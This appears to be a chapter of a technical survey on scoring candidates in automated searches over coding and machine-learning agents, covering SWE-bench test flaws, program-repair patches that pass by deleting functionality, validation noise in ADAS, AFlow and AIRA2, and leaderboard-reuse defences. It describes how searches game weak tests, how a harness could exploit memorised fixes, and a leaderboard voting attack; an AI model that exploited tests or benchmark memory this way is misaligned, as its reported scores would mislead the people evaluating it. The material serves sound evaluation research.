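A huge penalty suits faults that occur on every run, such as a syntax error. But agents also crash for temporary reasons, such as a lost network connection. If the verifier gave −10¹² to each crashed run and averaged over 100 runs, one lost connection would lower an otherwise excellent agent's average score to about −10¹⁰. For agents, it is safer to apply the penalty only when the code itself is unusable and to score a crashed run as 0.

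Partial credit can make a search much faster. Suppose a program has to convert durations to minutes, and its five tests use the inputs "45m", "0m", "2h", "3d" and "abc", where "abc" should produce an error. The current version handles only minutes, so it passes two tests and still needs support for hours, days and invalid input. Each revision has an independent 1/5 chance of adding each missing feature, and revisions never break anything. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a search that keeps only improvements has to add all three features in the same revision, which takes 125 attempts on average. With partial credit, it keeps each feature as it appears and needs about 9 attempts on average.

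The same rule can fail badly on a typical SWE-bench task, which has one fail-to-pass test and 51 pass-to-pass tests. The table compares four possible patches. Its last column weights the two groups of tests equally, however many tests each contains.

| Patch | Fail-to-pass | Pass-to-pass | All or nothing | Share of all tests | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 of 1 | 51 of 51 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
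| Real fix with a side effect | 1 of 1 | 48 of 51 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Deletes the faulty feature | 1 of 1 | 31 of 51 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Complete fix | 1 of 1 | 51 of 51 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If fitness is the share of all tests passed, the empty patch beats everything except the complete fix. A search that keeps only improvements would stay with the empty patch and discard the real fix that needs one more correction. Equal weights solve this problem, but deleting the faulty feature then scores well above the empty patch. To reach a proper repair from there, the search would have to restore the feature, which would bring back the bug and lower the score to 0.50.

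Partial credit therefore helps when a higher-scoring candidate needs fewer revisions to become a complete solution. When a higher score doesn't mean this, keeping lower-scoring candidates in an archive at least lets the search return to them.

### Two kinds of error

A test suite can accept a wrong program or reject a right one. Let $q$ be the share of tasks that an agent really solves, $\alpha$ the probability that the tests accept a wrong solution, and $\beta$ the probability that they reject a right one. The agent's expected score is

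$$S = q(1-\beta) + (1-q)\alpha = \alpha + (1 - \alpha - \beta)\,q.$$

Suppose the hidden tests pass 5% of wrong solutions ($\alpha = 0.05$) and fail 15% of correct ones ($\beta = 0.15$). An agent that correctly solves 40% of tasks then scores 37%, and one that correctly solves 60% scores 53%. The better agent's lead shrinks from 20 points to 16, so detecting it with the same confidence takes roughly 1.6 times as many runs.

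This is the harmless case, in which the tests have the same error rates for every candidate. When the rates differ between candidates, the search also selects for whatever makes the tests err in a candidate's favour.

### Tests that accept wrong programs

Researchers in automated program repair faced this problem long before language models could write patches. GenProg, first published in 2009, starts with a buggy program and a set of tests, at least one of which fails. It mutates copies of the program, runs the tests on them and repeats until a copy passes them all. In 2012 its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs, for $8 each.

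*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE. Most of the reported patches did not give correct outputs even for the inputs in the test suite, because the software that ran the tests had errors. The tests were also too weak. In an earlier version of the analysis, Qi and colleagues report that the overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were wrong and amounted to deleting functionality.

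Deletion works because a test suite usually checks only part of what a program does. If a program crashes on a rare type of image, removing the code that reads such images stops the crash. The failing test may then pass, and no other test fails unless it uses an image of that type.

Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a repair system that can only delete functionality. It produced at least as many correct patches, and at least as many patches that passed the tests, as GenProg, RSRepair and AE. On this evidence, being able to write new code did not help the more elaborate searches.

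A test suite that rejects nearly all wrong programs can still be unreliable as the target of a search, because wrong programs are much more common than correct ones. Suppose one candidate patch in 1,000 is correct and the tests accept 1% of the wrong ones. For every correct patch that passes, about ten wrong ones also pass, so a search that stops at the first passing patch will usually return a wrong one.

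Such patches count as successes if the same tests guide the repair and judge the result. In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), Smith, Barr and colleagues avoided this by using student programs from an introductory course that had two independent test suites. The instructor wrote one, and a tool generated the other to exercise every branch of a correct solution. One suite could guide the repair while the other checked whether the patch worked more generally.

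Smith and colleagues found that when a program already passed most of its tests, the repair tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them. Novice programmers working from the same tests also produced patches that fitted the tests too closely, and the tools did no worse. This suggests that weak tests were at least partly to blame.

A wrongly accepted patch affects a search over agents less directly, because the search discards the patch but may keep the harness that produced it. If weak tests often accept patches that silence an error without fixing its cause, a harness that encourages such patches will score higher and pass that tendency on to its descendants.

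### Tests that reject right programs

By early 2026, scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. It audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. OpenAI reported in February that 59.4% of these tasks had serious flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to solve. The audit covered only difficult tasks, so this rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. However, the 82 flawed tasks it found make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks, so at least that share is flawed.

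The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required a particular implementation. For example, the code checker pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of programs, and one task was to make this tool read Python's type hints. The developers' fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name isn't in the issue describing the task, so a patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails before any test runs.

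Jimenez and colleagues had tried to prevent this by dropping tasks whose tests caused import errors on the old code. The pylint task should have been dropped, because `get_annotation` did not exist before the fix, but it stayed in the benchmark. *SWE-Factory* also recommends leaving out tasks whose tests can't run before the fix, because such tasks make models look less capable than they are.

In another 18.8% of the audited tasks, the tests checked behaviour that the issue did not describe. For example, one fix in the mathematics library SymPy resolved three issues. The benchmark gives the agent only one of them, but the tests cover all three. Models often solved the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

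An impossible task lowers every candidate's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking. But it still costs money to run, and it can steer the search toward the wrong improvements. The Darwin Gödel Machine bases each change on a task that the parent failed. Suppose 10 of its 60 tasks are impossible. They account for 21% of the failures (10 of 48) of an agent that solves 12 tasks, and 83% (10 of 12) of the failures of an agent that solves 48. As the agents improve, more of the changes are therefore aimed at mistakes the agent didn't make. Impossible tasks would also use up more of the evaluation budget in the system by Liu and colleagues, which gives extra weight to tasks that some agent has already failed.

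Flawed tasks can also change the ranking by rewarding memory. In one Django task, which is among the 200 that Zhang and colleagues use, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 solved the task, and its reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's later release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of some of the original fixes, in several cases word for word. A harness that prompted the model to recall later versions of the software could gain points on such tasks without getting better at repairing code.

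OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that recommendation in July 2026. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Some have overly strict tests, some leave out requirements that the tests enforce, and others have misleading instructions. OpenAI also found tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix can pass.

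Broken tasks don't always lower a score. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers in the audit marked 249 tasks as broken, leaving 482, so at least 105 of the passes must have been on tasks they considered broken. Low coverage was the most common complaint for only about 69 tasks. On the others, the model presumably guessed or remembered what the tests required.

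### Checking and strengthening tests

Adding more tests can help when the existing ones are weak, but each new test needs a correct expected result. A tool can easily generate new inputs, but if it takes the expected outputs from the faulty program, the new tests may require the buggy behavior. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) reports an early attempt to generate tests for 224 bugs in Java programs. The generated tests often changed which patch the repair system produced, but were not effective at replacing wrong patches with correct ones.

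Language models have made it easier to check tests against the task description. The SWE-bench Pro audit began with an automatic filter that read each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. OpenAI then gave the flagged tasks to agents that could run the tests and inspect the project, which helped them distinguish requirements a careful programmer could infer from those nobody could. Several agents examined each task independently, and a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The audit found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

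Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 flagged tasks. They formed an opinion from the description, tests and reference solution before seeing the automatic analysis. They marked 249 tasks as broken, which is 34.1% of all 731 tasks. For the kinds of flaw the agents reported, the engineers' judgements overlapped in 74% of cases. "Not broken" was not the most common human label for any flagged task, so the filter seems to raise few false alarms. It is less clear how many broken tasks the filter misses, because neither review covered the 445 tasks it did not flag.

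A search could use the same procedure before it starts and either drop or correct the broken tasks. Dropping them removes the impossible tasks but doesn't strengthen the remaining tests. To correct a task, someone has to add the missing requirement to the description or rewrite the test to accept any valid solution.

Audits of this kind are better at finding tests that reject correct programs than tests that accept wrong ones. Failures give auditors a reason to look, but a wrongly accepted patch looks like any other success. The February audit had little chance of finding wrongly accepted patches because it examined only tasks that o3 often failed. In the July audit, the engineers chose low coverage as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with the 4.1% that the agents reported.

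## Validation accuracy as fitness

The tests in the last section can tell working programs from broken ones, but they can't rank the working ones, which is the comparison that matters for many tasks. A program that sorts customer complaints by topic may run without errors and return a valid topic every time, yet choose the right one for only 70% of complaints. Validation accuracy can rank such programs if people have already sorted some complaints to check them against.

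This works for any task with labelled examples. Nobody has to write a game engine or think of the cases that a test should cover. The score is also close to what the search is really after, which is the share of future examples that the candidate will get right. Call that share $a$. If the validation set holds $n$ examples drawn at random from the same source as the future ones, the measured accuracy equals $a$ on average, and its standard error is

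$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

For a candidate with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is 8.9 percentage points with 20 examples, 2.8 with 200 and 0.9 with 2,000. Enlarging a test suite doesn't reliably reduce error in this way, since more tests of the same kind won't reveal the behaviour that they all miss. But the standard errors above assume that nobody used the examples to choose the candidate. A search uses them to choose candidates in every round, and the best of many noisy scores is usually higher than that candidate's true accuracy.

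### Two searches over agent designs

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024) describes validation accuracy as a common way to judge how an agent will do on unseen data, and uses it. In the paper's method, Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 writes each new agent as a Python function. It reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, proposes a different design, and revises it twice. The system then runs the agent on the validation data, and GPT-4 gets up to five attempts to repair any errors. The system adds every resulting agent to the archive, whatever its score.

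The archive normally starts with agents designed by people. One uses *chain of thought*, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Another has several copies of the model debate the question. All the agents ran on GPT-3.5 to save money, and one search, including its evaluation, cost about $300 to $500.

| Task | Validation questions | Test questions | Runs per question | Best human design (test) | Best evolved agent (test) |
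|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (grid puzzles) | 20 | 60 | 5 | 8.0% | 13.7% |
| DROP (reading) | 128 | 800 | 1 | 65.8 | 79.4 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 128 | 800 | 1 | 39.0% | 53.4% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 128 | 800 | 1 | 65.9% | 69.6% |
| GPQA (science) | 32 | 166 | 5 | 31.6% | 34.6% |

The reading scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that overlaps with the reference answer.

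The validation samples were small. In mathematics, a score of 53.4% on 128 questions has a 95% margin of error of about ±8.6 points, compared with ±3.5 on the 800 test questions. A search can still find large improvements despite this noise, and the evolved agents led by about 14 points in reading and mathematics. Their leads of 3 to 4 points on MMLU and GPQA could be due to chance.

Running each question five times removes only part of the noise. Hu and colleagues report a margin of ±3.9 points for the best ARC agent, which is what 300 independent answers would give. But the test had only 60 puzzles, and an agent that solves a puzzle once is more likely to solve it again. If its five attempts always agreed, the margin would be ±8.7 points, so the true margin is somewhere between the two. For the 20 validation puzzles, the same calculation gives a margin between ±7 and ±15 points for an agent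 whose accuracy is about 14%.

Another weakness of the ARC result is that Hu and colleagues ran every evolved agent on the test puzzles and picked the top three by test accuracy, so 13.7% is probably a little high.

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) runs each candidate more times. Its candidates are *workflows*, programs that call a language model at fixed points, for example to draft an answer, review it and vote among several drafts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet edits the workflows and GPT-4o-mini runs them. AFlow randomly splits each dataset into 20% for validation and 80% for testing, which gives 200 validation questions for each of two reading benchmarks and about 123 for a set of hard mathematics problems. It runs each new workflow five times on the validation questions, and the search lasts up to 20 rounds.

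AFlow draws the next parent from the highest-scoring workflows and the original one, with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{0.2}{n} + 0.8\,\frac{e^{0.4(s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{0.4(s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

where $s_i$ is the validation score of workflow $i$, $s_{\max}$ is the highest score and $n$ is the number of workflows in the draw. The first term gives each of them some chance. The second strongly favours the leader. If scores are in percentage points, a workflow five points behind has only about 14% of the leader's weight in that term, so an error of a few points can change which designs the search develops. This makes the extra runs worth paying for.

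To keep the cost down, AFlow also shrinks the validation set. Before the search starts, it runs a blank workflow five times and keeps only the questions whose scores varied a lot. Questions that nearly all workflows get right, or nearly all get wrong, do little to rank them. However, the average over the remaining questions no longer estimates accuracy on the whole task. A new workflow's score doesn't change if it solves questions that the blank one always missed, or if it fails questions that the blank one always answered correctly. The test set includes both kinds of question, so new failures would show up there, but only after the search is over.

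On the test sets of six benchmarks, AFlow's workflows averaged 80.3%, compared with 72.8% for a single direct call to GPT-4o-mini and 76.0% for the best human design, which takes the consensus of five answers. The lead over the human design is 4.3 percentage points, or 5.7% in relative terms, which is the figure in the abstract. Most of it comes from a few benchmarks. The lead over the best human design was 9.8 points on MBPP, a set of short programming problems, but 0.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

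Zhang and colleagues also reran Meta Agent Search, with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-3.5. It averaged 67.2%, less than the direct call. They blame an inefficient search algorithm, but that can't be the whole explanation if the rerun started from the usual archive. That archive includes chain of thought, which scored 74.7% in the same comparison, so returning the best agent in the archive should have done about as well. Either the rerun left the human designs out of the final choice, or worse agents got higher validation scores than those designs.

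The two methods also differ in what information the proposer receives from an evaluation. In Meta Agent Search, GPT-4 receives a candidate's overall score but not which questions the candidate missed. Hu and colleagues call this wasteful and suggest giving GPT-4 the detailed logs. AFlow gives its proposer such logs, including the workflow's predictions and the expected answers. They help the proposer find mistakes, but they leave the validation answers as exposed as the tests in the Darwin Gödel Machine.

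Later work has automated more of this approach. AFlow gives its search building blocks that people wrote, such as "review and revise", while *A²Flow* (2025) describes a search that extracts its own from examples. It reports improvements over the leading alternatives of 2.4% on general tasks and 19.3% on embodied tasks, in which an agent acts in an environment.

### Agents that build machine-learning models

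Validation accuracy is an even more natural fitness measure when the candidate is a machine-learning program. MLE-bench consists of past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a dataset. The agent receives labelled training data and writes a program that trains a model and predicts the missing labels of a test set. The benchmark scores these predictions and checks whether they would have won a medal against the human competitors. *ScienceFlow* (2026) calls MLE-bench the de facto standard for agents of this kind. Most of these agents work by search, which evolves the model-building program but leaves the agent that writes it unchanged.

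A check that the program runs would be of little use as fitness here, because agents that submit valid predictions at similar rates can have very different medal rates. *MARS* (2026) lists leaderboard results in which InternAgent had a valid submission rate of 88.9% and a medal rate of 24.4%, while ML-Master 2.0 had rates of 93.3% and 42.2%.

*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) splits such an agent into two parts. The *search policy* selects which program to develop next, and the *operators* are the kinds of edit a language model can make to it. By trying different combinations of the two, the team raised the medal rate on MLE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, from 39.6% to 47.7%.

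Toledo and colleagues also found that choosing the final program by validation score often led to the wrong choice. A real competitor has to choose this way, but in an oracle experiment they chose by test score instead. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), a later Meta paper with several of the same authors, reports that this raised medal rates by 9 to 13 percentage points. In many runs, then, the search had found a program good enough for a medal but submitted a different one.

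The oracle result is only a rough measure of the harm from bad validation scores. Test scores are noisy too, so choosing the program with the highest one partly rewards luck on the test set, and no real selection rule could gain the full 9 to 13 points. The result can also miss some of the harm, because the experiment changed only the final choice. *ScienceFlow* notes that a gap between validation and test results can misdirect the search itself. If a misleading score kept the search on a poor design for hours, the oracle could still choose only from the programs that this search produced.

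### Self-reported and externally computed accuracy

Much of the gap may come from how these agents measured accuracy. In AIDE, an earlier agent for such competitions, and in AIRA-dojo, the system from Toledo and colleagues, the agent decided how to validate each program. Its code set aside part of the training data, calculated a score and reported it to the search. One program could use a single split and the next could average over five, so the search compared scores calculated in different ways on different examples. The search could also extract the wrong score from a program's output, or miss the score.

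A self-reported score can also be completely wrong. Hambardzumyan and colleagues give an example from a competition to predict which of two chatbot answers a person preferred, or whether they called it a tie. The competition scores models by log-loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the correct outcome. A perfect model scores 0, and one that gives each outcome a probability of one third scores 1.10.

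The agent's program stored the correct outcomes as text, such as `winner_model_a`, but set the scoring function's labels to the numbers 0, 1 and 2. The function found no matches and returned 0.0, a perfect score, for any predictions, without an error message. The model itself was unremarkable, but no later program can beat that score, so a search that uses the reported score as fitness will keep this program as its best until the end.

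Nothing suggests that the agent intended this. The bug went undetected because the code being evaluated also calculated its own score. A separate program that calculates the score from the predictions would have avoided it.

*An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code. The agents had to model how people play a word game in which players on a network share letters. Each agent explored the training data on its own and submitted one script, which a fixed outside pipeline then scored on games the agent had never seen. The scores came after the agents had finished, so they didn't guide a search, but the setup shows two decisions that the designer of an outside scorer has to get right.

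The dataset has 62,700 records but only 28 game sessions, and He and colleagues put each session entirely in either the training or the validation data. Splitting individual records at random would have put moves from the same game in both, so a model could have scored well by recognising the game. Splitting by session avoids this, but each validation set then contains only 9 or 10 independent games, even though it has thousands of records.

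The other decision is what to measure. Players in the word game are idle most of the time, so a model that always predicts "idle" would be accurate but useless. He and colleagues instead measured how well the model ranks moments when a player takes each action above moments when the player doesn't. They also used a second measure that counts only the rare actions.

### How AIRA2 scores its candidates

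AIRA2 (Hambardzumyan et al.) uses externally computed scores throughout the search. Up to eight agents work in parallel, each with its own GPU. Each agent revises one existing program or combines two, runs its own experiments and submits a new program.

The system picks parents by rank rather than score because competitions use different measures on different scales. In a population of $N$ programs, the program with rank $r$ has weight $(N - r + 1)^5$. In a population of 100, the tenth-best program has 62% of the best program's weight, and the fiftieth has about 3%. Using ranks also limits the effect of an absurdly high score, although the program in the log-loss example would still have ranked first.

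AIRA2 splits the labelled data at random into three parts before the search begins, and keeps the same split for every program and every repeat of the search. The agents train their models on 80% of the data. Another 10% is the search set, and the last 10% is a selection set that the search never uses. The agents can't see the labels in the search or selection sets. When an agent submits a program, the system runs it in a separate container, a clean copy of the computing environment, and returns only the score on the search set. At the end, the system chooses the program with the best score on the selection set, and that program's predictions for the competition's test set give the final result.

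This protocol, called Hidden Consistent Evaluation in the paper, has drawbacks. The models learn from only 80% of the labelled data, and the system doesn't retrain the winner on the rest, whereas the rival agents could use all of it. Someone also has to prepare the splits for each competition. Hiding the labels only works if the agent can't find a public copy of the dataset.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, three times each, and removed one component at a time. They measured its percentile rank on the human leaderboard, where 100 is first place and 0 is last.

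| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, 8 GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| No evolution, every program written from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Self-reported scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |

Without the protocol, the percentile rank was 15.0 points lower at 24 hours and 19.7 points lower at 72 hours. The paper's text gives smaller but still large effects of 13.0 and 18.4 points. Each average has a standard error of about 4 points. If we treat the versions as independent, the 15.0-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors of the difference, and the 19.7-point gap is about 3.6.

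At 24 hours, using self-reported scores had lowered the system's performance as much as running it on one GPU instead of eight. After that, the one-GPU version gained almost 7 more points, while the version with self-reported scores gained nothing from the extra computing time because those scores didn't show which programs were better.

### Why a shared split helps

The ablation removes the whole protocol at once, so it doesn't show how much each part contributes. But a small example shows how much difference a shared split alone can make.

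Suppose one model has a true accuracy of 0.80 and another 0.82, and each score comes from 200 validation examples. If each model has its own random split, their errors are independent and the variances add up. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.82 \times 0.18}{200}} \approx 0.039.$$

The true difference of 0.02 is about half the standard error of the measured difference, so under a normal approximation, the worse model gets the higher score about 31% of the time.

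Now suppose that both models run on the same 200 examples. Examples that both get right, or both get wrong, cancel out of the comparison. Only the examples on which exactly one model is right affect the difference. If these make up 8% of all examples, the better model must be the correct one on 5% and the worse model on 3%, because the two shares have to differ by 2%. The standard error of the difference becomes

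$$\sqrt{\frac{0.08 - 0.02^2}{200}} \approx 0.020$$

and the worse model wins only about 16% of the time. To get the same reliability from separate splits, each model would need about 770 examples.

The benefit of sharing the split depends on how similar the models are. If their errors were unrelated, they would disagree on about 31% of the examples, and sharing would make no difference. Sharing helps most when models make the same mistakes, as evolved programs often do because they are usually small revisions of their parents.

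In a long search, a wrong ranking has lasting effects because a program keeps its score for as long as it stays in the population. A program that scored well on a lucky validation split may become a parent repeatedly, while a better program with an average split looks worse.

A shared split can't remove every error. If its 200 examples include too few of some difficult kind, every model gets a misleading score for that kind. The ranking is then consistently wrong for models that differ mainly on such examples, and the search can adapt to this error over many rounds. Fresh splits would average the error out if the search scored each program on many of them.

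### Noise or memorised data

Earlier research found that test results got worse when a search ran longer, and attributed this to overfitting on the validation data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues argue that the decline came from inconsistent evaluation instead.

They first reproduced the decline. When the agents reported their own scores, test performance peaked early and then fell. With the new protocol, it kept rising. They then compared two ways of choosing the final program from the same search, by its score on the search set and by its score on the selection set. Test results kept improving even when they chose by search score, and choosing by selection score did only marginally better. If the programs had become fitted to the search set, choosing by search score should have given worse and worse test results over time.

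The protocol also left less to gain from better selection. Choosing by test score would have raised the percentile rank by about 4 points at 24 hours and slightly less at 72 hours. These gains can't be compared directly with the 9 to 13 points in the earlier oracle experiment, because that experiment measured medal rate.

The averages show stagnation more than the decline described in this account. From 24 to 72 hours, the percentile rank with self-reported scores fell by only half a point, far less than its standard error, and the medal rate rose from 46.5% to 47.5%.

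The comparison is good evidence that AIRA2 did not overfit its search set within 72 hours, but weaker evidence about the earlier agents. Those agents validated their programs on labelled data that they could read, so they could tune a program to individual examples. AIRA2 both hid the labels and made the split consistent, and either change could have stopped a decline. Separating the two effects would require running the search with a fixed split and visible labels, or with hidden labels and a split that changes for each program.

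The bug in the chatbot competition is a third possible cause, distinct from an unlucky split and memorisation. A false perfect score permanently halts progress. Hambardzumyan and colleagues reasonably count such bugs as part of the evaluation noise, but a larger or better-chosen validation set would not fix them.

The finding may also depend on the size of the search. Training a model can take hours, and on the most demanding competitions an agent with one GPU evaluates only about 1 to 20 programs per day. At that rate, eight GPUs evaluate at most about 480 programs in three days. A search over prompts or short programs can evaluate many more, and each choice based on the same examples is another chance to overfit to them. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power. A search may then need a selection rule that also penalises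 changes with little evidence behind them.

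## How much of a winning score is luck

The best of many noisy scores usually overstates its candidate, because lucky candidates are more likely to come out on top. The size of the excess depends on how noisy the scores are and how many candidates compete. Suppose $N$ candidates have the same true score $\mu$, and their measured scores have independent, roughly normal errors with standard error SE. The highest measured score is then, on average,

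$$\mathbb{E}[\text{best score}] \approx \mu + \mathrm{SE} \cdot m_N$$

where $m_N$ is the expected value of the largest of $N$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

### Forty equal candidates

Suppose a search set has 60 tasks, and every candidate always solves 24 of them, never solves 12, and solves each of the other 24 half the time. Each candidate's true score is then 60%. The number of tasks a candidate solves in one run has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{24 \times 1/4} \approx 2.4$, or 4.1 percentage points. With 40 candidates, the best score should be about $m_N = 2.16$ standard deviations above the true score. That is 60 + 2.16 × 4.1, or about 69%, even though all the candidates are equally good.

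| Candidates | $m_N$ | Expected best score, one run per task | Expected best score, four runs per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 66% | 63% |
| 40 | 2.16 | 69% | 64% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 70% | 65% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 73% | 67% |

The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates, so most of it comes early. Someone who ran the winner again would expect 60%, and might mistake the 9-point drop for overfitting.

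Real candidates differ in true score, so the winner's lead is partly deserved. Suppose the true scores are normally distributed around 60% with a standard deviation of 3 points. The top scorer among 40 candidates then gets about 71%, while its true score is about 64% on average. The search has found a better agent, but about two-thirds of the apparent improvement is luck.

### Lucky runs and lucky tasks

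Repeated runs average out the coin flips. They don't help if the 60 tasks happen to be easier, or to suit a candidate better, than the tasks it will meet later. If the tasks are a random sample, the variance of a candidate's score has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_T^2 + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{k}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of tasks and $k$ is the number of runs per task. $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of the solve rate across tasks (0.14 in the example), and $\sigma_R^2$ is the average variance between runs on the same task (0.10). One run per task gives a standard error of 6.3 points, and unlimited runs per task would only reduce it to 4.8.

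In the example, task luck can't decide the winner, because every candidate finds the same tasks hard and their scores rise or fall together. It affects the ranking when candidates have different strengths. In the extreme case, each candidate solves its own random 60% of all possible tasks and always gets the same result on the same task. The standard error is again 6.3 points, and the best of 40 candidates scores about 74%. Rerunning this winner on the same 60 tasks would give the same score every time, which could be mistaken for strong confirmation, but it would score 60% on new tasks.

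### Scores that shape later candidates

So far the candidates have not depended on each other's scores. For $k$ candidates fixed in advance and $n$ random examples, Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound on the chance that any measured accuracy $\hat a_i$ is more than $\varepsilon$ from the true accuracy $a_i$:

$$\Pr\big(\text{some } |\hat a_i - a_i| > \varepsilon\big) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$$

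Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that one candidate's score has an error of at least $\varepsilon$ on $n$ examples to $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$, and the union bound adds up these chances across candidates. The number of examples needed therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates. Keeping all errors below 5 points with 95% confidence takes about 1,480 examples for 40 candidates and about 2,400 for 4,000.

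An evolutionary search breaks the assumption because the proposer writes each candidate using earlier scores on the same examples. A different sample would have produced different scores, and therefore a different next candidate. Counting only the $k$ candidates that the search ran leaves out those it would have run on other samples.

Blum and Hardt show how much a search can raise its score by using earlier scores alone. An attacker submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote on each question. With 400 lists and 4,000 questions, the best single list should score about 52%, but the vote should reach about 57%, even though it would get 50% on new questions. For $k$ lists and $n$ questions, this gap between the score and the true accuracy grows with $\sqrt{k/n}$, whereas for $k$ candidates fixed in advance it grows only with $\sqrt{\log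 k / n}$.

Ordinary analysis can have the same effect without any attack. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated data with 10,000 random features and random labels, split into a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. Their analyst keeps the features whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets, then builds a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scores over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier can truly beat 50% on random labels.

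### Thresholdout and the Ladder

Both papers propose algorithms that stand between the analyst and the holdout data and limit what each answer reveals.

Dwork and colleagues call their algorithm Thresholdout. The analyst may study the training data freely. For each candidate, the algorithm compares the training score with the holdout score. If they differ by less than a threshold $T$ plus random noise, it returns the training score, so the analyst learns only that the two roughly agree. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout score plus noise and deducts one from a budget $B$. It stops answering when the budget reaches zero.

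The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much an output depends on any single record. With suitable settings, there is a high probability that all answers will be within a chosen tolerance of the true values until the budget runs out. The number of questions can be exponential in the size of the holdout set, as long as few of the candidates overfit the training data.

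For 1,000 questions, a budget of 10 and a tolerance of 5 points at 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 69 million holdout examples. Dwork and colleagues say that the constants in the proof aren't meant for direct use. With much looser settings ($T$ = 0.04), Thresholdout prevented the overfitting in their simulation. A later error bound in *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) is still at least $T/\sqrt{\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the accepted risk of error, or 18 points at 95% confidence and the same $T$.

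Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competition leaderboards, which need an accurate score only for the best submission so far. If a new submission beats the best score by more than a step $\eta$, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of $\eta$. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the submission didn't improve enough.

With a step of 5 points, the published score can rise at most about 20 times, however many submissions there are. This leaves few enough possible histories for the union bound to cover every candidate that could arise in any of them. Blum and Hardt prove that the published best score stays within about $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$ of the true best, up to a constant factor, whatever strategy the participant uses. For 400 submissions and 4,000 examples, their formula allows an error of about 22 points even with the best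 $\eta$. But in simulations of the voting attack with 4,000 labels, the Ladder's error was no larger than chance would produce among that many random lists.

In the version they recommend in practice, a submission must beat the leader by one standard error of the paired difference rather than by a fixed step. This is a lenient test, with a significance level of roughly 0.15. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality and got nearly the same ranking as Kaggle. After correction for multiple comparisons, only two of the submissions ranked second to tenth differed significantly from the winner.

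*Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a separate test on data with shuffled labels. When participants saw full scores, they could identify features that fitted the public data by chance. As they added more of these features, the public error fell while the final error rose. With the Ladder, they could identify only a few such features.

For evolutionary search, the Ladder has two drawbacks. Its guarantee weakens if one participant uses several accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) reports that the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel searches that share their findings but keep separate leaderboards have the same problem. The Ladder also withholds the scores of candidates that don't improve on the best score so far, and the archives in the Darwin Gödel Machine and similar systems use those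 scores to choose parents.

### Reuse without much overfitting

In practice, people have reused test data for years with less damage than these attacks suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) compared the public rankings in 120 Kaggle competitions, which participants could see and adapt to, with the final rankings, which used separate data. It found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

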